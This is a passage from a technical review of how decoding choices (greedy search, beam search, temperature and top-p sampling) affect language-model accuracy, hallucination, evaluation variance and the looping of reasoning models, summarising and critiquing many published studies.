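*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) found one of the steepest declines in accuracy as temperature rises. In its test, a model turns an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and a model then has to recover the expression from the words alone. The researchers ran Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024, at eleven temperatures with five random seeds each. Accuracy was 35.7% at temperature 0, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0, and the standard deviation between seeds stayed below 1.5 points.

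Roughly a third of this drop came from format errors rather than bad arithmetic. The share of word problems that passed an automatic format check fell from 89.6% to 70.5%, which alone would have lowered accuracy to about 28%.

Accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7% for expressions nested five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature for those with only two levels. Describing a deeper expression requires more correct choices in a row, and sampling can make an error at each one.

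In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) tested three models on 240 small arithmetic problems, telling them to output only the final number. The scores of two instruction-tuned models, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen2.5-3B, varied by no more than a point across temperatures, but OLMoE-7B, a base model, got worse as temperature rose. Mixtral and OLMoE are both sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so Grover concluded that instruction tuning matters more than sparsity.

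The result for the base model, OLMoE, is unreliable. The model almost never followed the instruction to give a bare number, and the marking took the first whole number in its output, which could easily have been copied from the question. Its fall from 5.8% to 3.8% is also a difference of only about five problems. The two tuned models had to produce only a few tokens, so sampling had few chances to cause an error.

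*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks. Temperatures up to 1.0 had essentially no effect on two Gemma 4 models, while Ministral 3, a lower-ranked model, lost 12 percentage points. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy search with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on two models and got opposite results. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) found two models that did much worse on mathematics with greedy search.

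| Model | Task | Greedy search | Sampling | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Expressions to words and back | 35.7% | 13.9% | 1.0 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | Mechanical engineering | 54% | 42% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition mathematics | 66.7% | 60.0% | 0.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Short arithmetic | 30.4% | 30.3% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Short arithmetic | 11.7% | 12.1% | 1.0 |
| OLMoE-7B (base) | Short arithmetic | 5.8% | 3.8% | 1.0 |
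| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | Logic questions | 95.0% | 97.2% | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | Mathematics | 61.7% | 73.3% | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 12.7% | 31.5% | 0.6 |

The two distilled DeepSeek models, both reasoning models, did better with sampling. *Beyond Sharpening* attributes the low greedy scores on mathematics to answers that looped or reached the length limit, so the models lost marks by failing to finish rather than by preferring wrong answers. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models. The mechanics study similarly used a temperature of 0 for models without reasoning and the default, usually about 1, for those with it.

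Not all reasoning models lose accuracy at low temperatures, though. *3DCodeBench* (2026) found no detectable difference in output quality between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0 for two of Google's Gemini 3 models.

Some published differences are too small to need an explanation. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on mathematics peaked at 32.1% at moderate temperatures, compared with 31.4% at 0, and suggests that some random exploration can help. These percentages represent 50 and 49 correct answers out of 156, and a difference of one answer is not evidence that exploration helps.

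Averages can also hide differences between questions. *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025), a study of how well models spot mistakes in machine-learning code, found no temperature that worked consistently well across models and types of mistake. Among the six strongest models, several types of mistake were easiest to catch at temperatures of 0.8 or 1.0, and others at low temperatures. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) likewise describes some questions as best answered almost deterministically and others with more exploration. Even for one model, there may be no single temperature that gives the best accuracy on every kind of question.

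### Average accuracy, spread and repeatability

People often recommend greedy search as "more reliable", which can mean that it is right more often, that its scores vary less, or that it gives the same output when rerun. It can have one of these properties without the others, since it can return the same wrong answer every time.

Sampled scores can vary widely between runs. In Song and colleagues' tests, the best and worst of Yi-1.5-9B's 128 runs on HumanEval differed by 27.5 points, or about 45 of the 164 problems. A single sampled run could therefore have greatly overstated or understated the model's accuracy. Averaging many runs, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, removes most of this risk.

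Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but the score still depends on which questions are in the test. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for calculating error bars, warns that a two-point gap between models is often within the noise, even on a test of a few thousand questions. For a model that gets about 80% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2 points either way. On HumanEval, a score near 50% has a margin of nearly 8 points.

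Renze and Guven found that a temperature of 0 didn't reduce accuracy, and they recommend it mainly for repeatability. However, it doesn't guarantee repeatability, because batching and rounding can change greedy output. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) cite *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) for double-digit percentage swings in accuracy between runs that should have been identical.

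A single greedy run also can't show how close the model came to a different answer. A question gets the same score whether the model would choose the right answer 51% of the time or 99% of the time. *The Invisible Gap* (2026), a study of Indian languages written in Roman letters, ran every model at a temperature of 0 and acknowledges that this made it impossible to tell whether a prompt fails consistently or only occasionally.

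Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that deterministic evaluation hides models' abilities as well as their weaknesses. They took four tests from GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tasks, and rewrote the questions without changing the right answers. For each of 17 models, they divided accuracy on the rewritten questions by accuracy on the originals. Claude kept 79% to 82% of its original accuracy with greedy search and 85% to 91% with sampling, and most of the other models showed a similar gap.

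But the "sampling" condition took a majority vote over ten answers, while greedy search gave only one. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of randomness from that of nine more attempts, and it doesn't show that one sampled answer is better than one greedy answer. A majority vote also estimates the model's most probable answer, so in a sense it optimises more thoroughly than greedy search. And because the measure is a ratio, a method can improve it by doing worse on the original questions.

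Their point about rare failures is stronger. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some request 1% of the time when sampling, a test with greedy decoding will probably never show it, but a service that samples will give about 100 such answers, on average, for every 10,000 times it receives the request. A safety test therefore has to use the same decoding method as the deployed service and run each request many times.

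Greedy scores help researchers compare training methods because they don't rise when training merely sharpens a model's distribution without changing which token ranks first. Such sharpening does raise sampled scores. In the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 raises sampled accuracy from 38% to 42%, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is right. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) uses greedy scores for this reason. It also found that greedy search did better than sampling at a temperature of 0.8 on school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

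Some results change little with the decoding method. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured how much step-by-step reasoning improved five models' performance on mathematics. Sampling at temperature 0.7 instead of using greedy search changed the measured gain by less than a point.

Rankings of models are less reliable, because they can change with the decoding method. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Song and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B scored 23.7 to Llama-3-8B's 23.5 with greedy search, but 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-32B scored 60.6% at temperature 0 and 65.0% at temperature 0.6. If one paper used greedy search and the next did not, readers could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

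## Factual errors and invented content

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement written as fact. Truth and faithfulness to a given source are separate. If a news article gives the wrong date for a fire, a summary that repeats the date is faithful but false. Correcting the date would make the summary true but unfaithful to the article. Researchers check truth against a reference such as Wikipedia, and faithfulness against the source alone.

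In the FActScore test of the Llama 2 chat model, beam search had a small advantage in factual accuracy and greedy search had none. Several older experiments found much larger differences between decoding methods.

### How each family produces errors

Sampling adds errors when it picks an improbable token where only one token is right. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Barack Obama was born in 1961", which becomes false if the year changes to 1962. If a model gives the right year a probability of 0.9, plain sampling writes a wrong one 10% of the time and greedy search never does. In a text with twenty such facts, plain sampling has a 12% chance of getting them all right.

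A wrong token can also lead to further errors. Once a model has written that a French footballer grew up in London, "England" becomes more probable as his national team. Later tokens then support the false claim, even if the sampler always picks the most probable one.

Optimisation keeps errors to which the model assigns high probability. Lee and colleagues read the greedy output of a model with 530 billion parameters and found two common kinds of mistake. The model mixed up similar names, crediting the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. It also invented facts, such as the claim that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister. Greedy search makes no random draws, so rerunning it would normally repeat these errors.

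*Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists greedy search, beam search and low temperatures among the causes of hallucination, because they can amplify false associations from training. However, while lowering the temperature makes a false answer more frequent if it is the model's top choice, it makes false answers rarer if the top choice is right. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses, accepts that a low temperature makes output more repeatable, but doesn't treat it as a remedy for hallucination, since it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

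### Open-ended text about the world

Lee and colleagues gave base models of five sizes the openings of texts, some true and some false, and compared greedy search with top-p sampling at 0.9. They used two automatic measures. One was the share of named people, places and other entities in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The other was the share of continuations that a separate model judged to follow from Wikipedia sentences. These are the results for true openings:

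| Model size | Method | Unsupported names | Continuations supported | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | Greedy search | 48.6% | 8.4% | 59.1% |
| 126 million | Top-p, 0.9 | 63.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 8.3 billion | Greedy search | 28.1% | 22.8% | 19.4% |
| 8.3 billion | Top-p, 0.9 | 40.6% | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| 530 billion | Greedy search | 20.9% | 31.9% | 15.9% |
| 530 billion | Top-p, 0.9 | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.1% |

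Greedy search did much better than top-p sampling at every model size. With greedy search, the 8.3-billion-parameter model produced a smaller share of unsupported names than a model 64 times as large did with top-p sampling. This is some of the best evidence that optimisation can reduce factual errors in free text.

The measures are rough. The share of unsupported names correlated well with one researcher's judgement (−0.77), but less well with a majority vote that included two crowdworkers (−0.46). It can also miss obvious falsehoods if they contain no names to check. For example, after the opening "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", greedy search added that eating too much red meat, sugar or fat would also prevent it.

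Training made at least as much difference as decoding. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model further on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to each sentence and making the model predict only the later part. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, the model's share of unsupported names fell from 33.3% to 18.3%, lower than the original model's share with greedy search.

### Factual-nucleus sampling

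Lee and colleagues also designed a sampler that becomes less random as a sentence goes on. They reasoned that the words "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false by themselves, whereas the words that complete the sentence can. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, is top-p sampling with a value of p that changes at each token:

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3:

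1. The sentence starts with p at 0.9.
2. The value falls to 0.59 at the fifth token and 0.35 at the tenth.
3. From the twelfth token it stays at 0.3.
4. After a full stop, it returns to 0.9.

Top-p sampling at 0.3 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.3. It is therefore close to greedy search late in a sentence and close to ordinary sampling at the start.

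Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Method | Unsupported names | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Decay only | 41.1% | 30.7% |
| Decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% |
| Decay, reset and floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% |

With the floor at 0.3, the method produced nearly as few unsupported names as greedy search and about a fifth as much repetition. It also produced fewer unsupported names than lowering p for the whole text, for the same amount of repetition. But it relies on facts coming late in the sentence. The year in "In 1961, Barack Obama was born" comes while p is still high.

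### Conversation

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) compared decoding methods on chatbots, some of which looked up Wikipedia passages before replying. The conversations came from a dataset in which one person had used Wikipedia to inform the other. The main measure was Knowledge F1, the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the passage that person had used.

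| Method | Knowledge F1 without lookup | Knowledge F1 with lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 17.6 | 26.5 |
| Top-p, 0.3 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Top-k, 10 | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 13.6 | 19.3 |

With lookup, replies from beam search and from top-p sampling at 0.3 overlapped almost equally with the human reply (23.1 and 23.0), but those from beam search used more of the relevant knowledge. Shuster and colleagues infer that sampled replies can be just as fluent while containing more hallucinations.

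This inference is plausible, but nobody rated hallucination for the different decoding methods. A reply gets a low Knowledge F1 if it contains a true fact from another passage, just as it does if it contains an invented fact. Human ratings of hallucination correlated strongly with Knowledge F1 (−0.95), but those ratings compared systems with different kinds of lookup.

Lookup mattered more than the decoding method. A chatbot with lookup and top-p sampling at 0.9 scored higher than one with beam search and no lookup. Human raters found some false content in 68% of replies from the chatbot without lookup, compared with 8% to 22% of replies from those with it, depending on the system.

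### Summaries

A summary allows a cleaner test of faithfulness, because the rater can read the whole source. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, had people check 200 summaries per method from each of two news collections. CNN/DM has fairly literal summaries, while XSum's are single sentences that depart further from the wording of the article. The figures are the shares of summaries with no factual error:

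| Method | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 98.0% | 43.5% |
| Greedy search | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 81.5% | 32.0% |

Sampling was the least faithful method on both CNN/DM and XSum. Beam search was more faithful than greedy search on CNN/DM but not on XSum, where the 1.5-point difference amounts to only three summaries.

The low XSum scores show how optimisation can preserve a fault in the training data. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 70% of XSum's human-written summaries contain details missing from the article. A model trained on these summaries assigns high probability to text that adds such details, so a search for probable text will often add them too.

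The XSum result for sampling needs some caution. In the automatic tests of the same model on XSum, the estimated error rate was about 76% at every value of p from 0.1 to 0.9. Top-p at 0.1 should nearly match greedy search, which had 65%, so the setting probably failed to take effect. For a second model, PEGASUS, the estimated error rate was 68% with both greedy search and top-p at 0.1, and rose steadily to 76% at 0.9, as expected.

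Wan and colleagues then made the search favour faithful summaries as well as probable ones, which helped after searching harder for probable text had not. For each candidate token, their method drafts the rest of the summary, scores the draft for faithfulness, and adds this score to the token's log-probability. In one example, the more probable word "World" led to an unfaithful summary, and the less probable "British" led to a faithful one. Combined with beam search, the method raised the share of error-free XSum summaries from 43.5% to 56.5%.

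### Questions about a picture

*Are Current Decoding Strategies Capable of Facing the Challenges of Visual Dialogue?* (Chaudhary, Tsani and colleagues, 2022) studies a guessing game in which a model looks at a photograph, asks five yes-or-no questions, and then guesses which object its partner has in mind. A question counts as a hallucination if it mentions an object that isn't in the photograph.

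| Method | Correct guesses | Mentioned objects not in the photograph | Games with a repeated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm-it | 51.4% | 15.1% | 30.3% |
| Beam search, width 3 | 47.1% | 18.3% | 38.5% |
| Top-p, 0.3 | 46.9% | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| Greedy search | 46.6% | 17.8% | 35.6% |
| Top-k, 5 | 45.1% | 22.8% | 14.9% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 44.6% | 23.8% | 12.4% |
| Plain sampling | 43.1% | 26.6% | 8.3% |

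More random methods produced more hallucinations and less repetition. Top-p at 0.3 did about as well as greedy search on all three measures, so slight randomness again did little harm. The best method, Confirm-it, generates candidate questions with beam search but chooses the one that would best confirm the model's current guess. As with the summaries, an objective designed for the task did better than probability alone.

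Chaudhary and colleagues also asked eight people to guess the object from the model's dialogues. They guessed correctly 67.5% of the time with top-p at 0.3, 68.0% with locally typical sampling and 59.5% with plain sampling. Locally typical sampling had produced more hallucinated objects (21.8%) than top-p at 0.3, so a moderate increase in hallucination didn't make the dialogues noticeably less useful to people. Greedy search and ordinary beam search weren't included in the human test.

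### Temperature in newer models

These four studies used base models or small models built for one task. In newer aligned models, temperatures between 0 and 1 usually make much less difference to hallucination. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of long conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, found that temperature had a negligible effect. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well answers kept to a given text at four temperatures. Most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02, but the score of Falcon-7B, an older small model, fell on one dataset from 0.60 at temperature 0 to 0.47 at temperature 1.

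*Grounded Optimization* (2026) even found fewer hallucinations at higher temperatures when GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrote personal documents. The average number of problems detected per output fell from 2.48 at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. But the totals imply only 25 outputs per setting, and the number of problems varied so much between outputs that the fall could easily be due to chance. With the paper's full set of safeguards, the count instead rose from three problems to six.

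The largest of these studies, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each. A program generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

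A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, while fabrication was lowest at one of the three higher temperatures in 53%. This count doesn't support Roig's conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models, because one of the three higher settings would be best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference.

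Roig found that temperature affected overall accuracy much less than the choice of model did. With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. At each model's best setting, fabrication ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for one of the smallest models, with a median of about 25%. Fabrication could also rise sharply with document length. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens and to 70% at 200,000.

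A model can be good at finding facts and still often invent them. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions that had an answer in a single document, but fabricated answers to 53% of the trap questions.

Temperatures above 1 are riskier. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) hid 16 labelled values in novels and asked a model to retrieve each one. At a temperature of 1, all the samplers did about equally well. At 1.5, with a million tokens of text, min-p retrieved 73% of the values, top-p 59% and plain sampling 48%. According to the paper, longer texts make the model less certain, so a sampler that admits improbable tokens sometimes picks wrong digits. Under greedy search, the entropy of the first token of the answer rose from 0.02 nats at 8,000 tokens to 0.37 at a million.

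### What one greedy answer hides

A single greedy answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one, but the token probabilities can partly show this. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that common software reports probabilities calculated at a temperature of 1 even when it picks tokens at a temperature of 0, so a developer can see the alternatives that greedy search didn't choose.

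But token probabilities mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model may split probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", even though both answers name the same city.

Semantic entropy tries to measure only the uncertainty about meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the temperature above 0.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. A common test is whether each answer implies the other.
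3. Work out each group's share of the answers, P(c).
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked who wrote the novel behind *The Best of Me*:

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Gayle Forman" | 3 | Forman |
| "It was Gayle Forman." | 2 | Forman |
| "Nicholas Sparks" | 2 | Sparks |
| "The author is Nicholas Sparks." | 2 | Sparks |
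| "John Green" | 1 | Green |

The groups have shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.35 + 0.37 + 0.23, or about 0.94. This is a warning that the answer may be wrong. Greedy search would probably have returned "Gayle Forman" with no sign of doubt.

Now suppose the model names the capital of France ten times, again in five wordings with the same frequencies. The entropy of the wordings is 1.56 for both questions. But all the answers about France mean "Paris", so their semantic entropy is 0.

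Disagreement between samples is a useful warning sign but far from reliable. *Decoding Memories* (2025) tested several hallucination detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, a related method that checks an answer against other samples. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.75 on four sets of questions and two older chat models. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5.

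Raising the temperature to make answers disagree more doesn't reliably improve hallucination detection. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher temperatures, fewer questions generally had all their answers in a single group, but detection did not consistently improve because some of the extra variety was unrelated to hallucination.

The method's main limit is that a model looks certain when it is consistently wrong. If all ten answers had been "Gayle Forman", the semantic entropy would have been 0, as it was for Paris. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) studied such confident hallucinations by sampling each answer ten times. At temperatures up to 0.5, 82% to 86% of the answers repeated the same false name or other entity. At 0.7, the share was 68% for a Mistral model and 72% for a Qwen model, and fewer than 7.1% of the new answers contained the correct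 one. At 1.0, the false answer came up less often, but the output became incoherent rather than correct. These rates apply only to errors that the models had made with confidence.

High semantic entropy can also be a false alarm. Ten different answers to "Name a novel by Nicholas Sparks" can all be right.

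## Why reasoning models repeat themselves under greedy decoding

Some reasoning models score much lower on mathematics with greedy search than with sampling, largely because their greedy answers repeat the same text until they reach a length limit. These loops were a well-known fault of GPT-2 and other early models. They became less severe as models grew and training data improved, but they are common again in reasoning models.

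### How often they loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The papers contain 60 problems. The researchers collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and stopped every response at about 30,000 tokens. (Repeating a run makes sense even at temperature 0, because greedy output varies on real hardware.)

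A response counted as looping if the same string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. A looser test, which looked for 10-token strings that appeared at least 10 times, raised the rate for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases checked were harmless, such as a solution that used the same long algebraic expression repeatedly.

Most of these models were made by distillation, which trains a "student" model on text written by a "teacher", usually a larger model. The table gives the share of responses that looped at temperature 0.

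| Model | Teacher | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini | 45% |

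Larger models looped less than smaller ones from the same family. Size doesn't fully explain the looping, though, since QwQ-32B and the largest distilled Qwen model both have 32 billion parameters but looped at very different rates. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had extra reinforcement learning, which made little difference to its looping.

Pipis and colleagues' main clue comes from comparing QwQ-32B with its two students. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more than seven times as often as QwQ-32B, so they conclude that errors in what the student learned are a key cause of looping.

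Looping was also more common on harder problems. The researchers took the five easiest and five hardest problems from each 15-problem exam, judging by the model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. This fits the idea that errors in learning contribute to looping, but harder problems also tend to need longer answers, which give a model more chances to start a loop.

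The Phi-4 models were the exception, looping more on easy problems. They often solved the problem and presented the answer, then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." So a loop doesn't always mean that the model failed to find the answer.

The ordinary instruction-following versions of Phi-4 and some Qwen models barely looped. Reasoning models probably loop more because they are trained on chains of thought, which often restate, recheck and start again, so the models learn to do the same. A smaller test on graduate-level science questions found the same differences between small and large models and between student and teacher models.

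Raising the temperature reduced looping in every model, and most of it was gone at the higher temperatures. Pipis and colleagues report that accuracy can also improve substantially, which agrees with the earlier results from *Beyond Sharpening*.

### When the right step is hard to recognise

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms that turn learning errors into loops. The first, which they call risk aversion, can occur when the model can either make progress on a solution or do something easy, such as restating the problem. The easy step is the same everywhere, but a weak model may be unable to work out the useful step, which depends on the details of the problem.

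Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common, and each has its own correct next step. In the training text, the writer takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and the easy step with probability p. The model can't tell the n situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q_0 for the easy step and q_1 to q_n for the others. Its average training loss is then:

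loss = −p log q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) Σ_i log q_i

The loss is lowest when each probability equals the share of the training text in which that step occurs:

q_0 = p, and q_i = (1 − p)/n

The model therefore learns the right probability for the easy step, but divides the probability of making progress among n candidates. With p = 0.3:

| Situations the model confuses, n | Easy step | Each candidate for the correct step | Greedy choice |
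|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Correct step |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | One of the two candidates |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | Easy step |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | Easy step |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | Easy step |

When n is 3 or more, greedy search takes the easy step, even though the writer of the training text took it only 30% of the time. If that step leads back to the same point, the model makes the same choice again. Divided probability also makes the mode a poor choice in translation, although there the probability is divided among equally good wordings rather than steps the model confuses with one another.

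We can use the formula for temperature to see how far sampling helps. These are the probabilities when n is 5:

| Temperature | Easy step | Correct step | Correct step, if the model could recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 60% |

A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, but usually onto a wrong path. No temperature can raise the probability of the correct step above one in six, which it reaches when all six options are equally likely. A model that gave the correct step the highest probability would do best with greedy search.

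### A test on small graphs

This mechanism is hard to check directly in a large model because nobody can list all the model's possible next steps, so Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial task. Each problem is a map with a start point connected to a junction, from which five separate paths lead to five endpoints. The model receives a scrambled list of connections and the name of the goal, and has to write out a walk to that goal.

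The training walks moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Past the junction, each point has only one way forward, so the junction is the only hard choice. To choose correctly there, the model would have to trace the paths ahead before taking a step, and models trained to predict the next token are known to learn this badly.

With greedy search, the trained model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, though picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. On a map with shorter paths, where the correct choice is easier to learn, the same kind of model didn't loop and was almost always right. Smaller models looped even with the shorter paths. On a version of the shorter map with more possible labels for the points, a twelve-layer model never returned from the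 junction to the start under greedy search, a two-layer model returned about 10 times per problem, and a one-layer model about 53 times.

In another version, the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, as people do when solving problems. The model still almost never succeeded with greedy search, but at a temperature of 1 it reached the goal 72% of the time. It needed 67.4 tokens on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

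One of the real chains of thought follows much the same pattern. An AIME problem pairs off the letters A to L at random, sorts the pairs alphabetically, and asks for the probability that the last pair contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly. It then kept restating that the two letters in each pair are in alphabetical order, and never noticed the useful fact that if the last pair contains G, no pair can come entirely from the letters after G.

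The researchers cut off the text where the final loop began and had both student and teacher continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for key insights. It found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's. At a temperature of 1.0, the counts were 32 for the teacher and 8 for the student, so more randomness helped the student, but it still did much worse than the teacher.

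### When the same mistake comes back

The second mechanism can occur without a hard choice. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each followed one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the start if that path was wrong. A model only has to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2.

The trained model came close, with errors of up to about 0.05. But a path that was slightly too probable on the first visit to the junction tended to be slightly too probable on later visits. Greedy search picks the most probable path however small its lead, so if one path has a probability of 0.21 on each visit and the others have a little less, it takes that path every time.

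The most probable path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. The model does not seem to have been simply copying its earlier choice, because the second most probable path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy search never takes it.

Greedy search went down its most-visited path almost 12 times per problem on average, and reached the goal in 44% of cases. At every temperature tested above 0, accuracy was about 99%. Walks at a temperature of 1 were also no longer than those of a perfect learner, at 29.6 tokens against 29.9. When the learning errors are this small, sampling almost completely prevents the repetition.

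Even a perfect model could repeat itself under greedy search, so calling this a learning error is slightly misleading. Such a model would give each of the five paths a probability of exactly 0.2, and if greedy search always broke the tie in favour of the same token, the search would take the same path forever. The training walks show no preference for untried paths, so the model can learn nothing from them that would help greedy search.

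Pipis and colleagues made their training walks favour new paths by subtracting 0.1 from the probability of each path already visited and sharing the amount removed among the unvisited ones. A model trained on these walks reached the goal every time with greedy search and never repeated a path. Greedy search can therefore avoid loops if the training text makes a new attempt more probable than a repeated one.

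The two mechanisms can also combine, so that a path that has just led to a dead end becomes the most probable next choice. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path half the time and four of the wrong ones 12.5% of the time each. The model can't distinguish between the untried paths, but it can recognise the one it has just tried. It should give that path its training probability of 0.125 and divide the remaining 0.875 among the other nine, about 0.097 each. Greedy search reached the goal in 15% of cases, and sampling at a temperature of 1 in 80%.

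In a real example of a recurring mistake, OpenThinker3-1.5B was solving a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of a sum, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. When the researchers restarted this student model and its teacher from the first contradiction at a temperature of 0.7, the student corrected the error in 19 of 50 continuations and the teacher in all 50. The right step was easy for the teacher, so this isn't a pure case of the second mechanism, which assumes several equally good options.

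### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen itself. In both AIME examples, the probability of the model's top token rose towards 1 as the repetition continued, much as Holtzman and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

Very little training data can produce this effect. Pipis and colleagues added walks that only looped, at a rate of one in a thousand, to the training set for the first graph task. This barely changed the model's first choice at the junction, but after several returns to the start, the model assigned a probability close to 1 to returning again. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from about 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%. Training data taken from the web presumably includes at least a few pages that repeat a phrase dozens of times.

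A strong model can start repeating itself when it continues a weak model's text. In the problem about divisibility by 22, the student eventually got past the contradiction, then got stuck again while listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. Given the text up to that point, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop.

### Relief without a cure

Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a "stopgap". Raising it reduces looping by making the model try other steps, but the model still gives too little probability to the right step, so its answers stay longer than they need to be. On real problems, too, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

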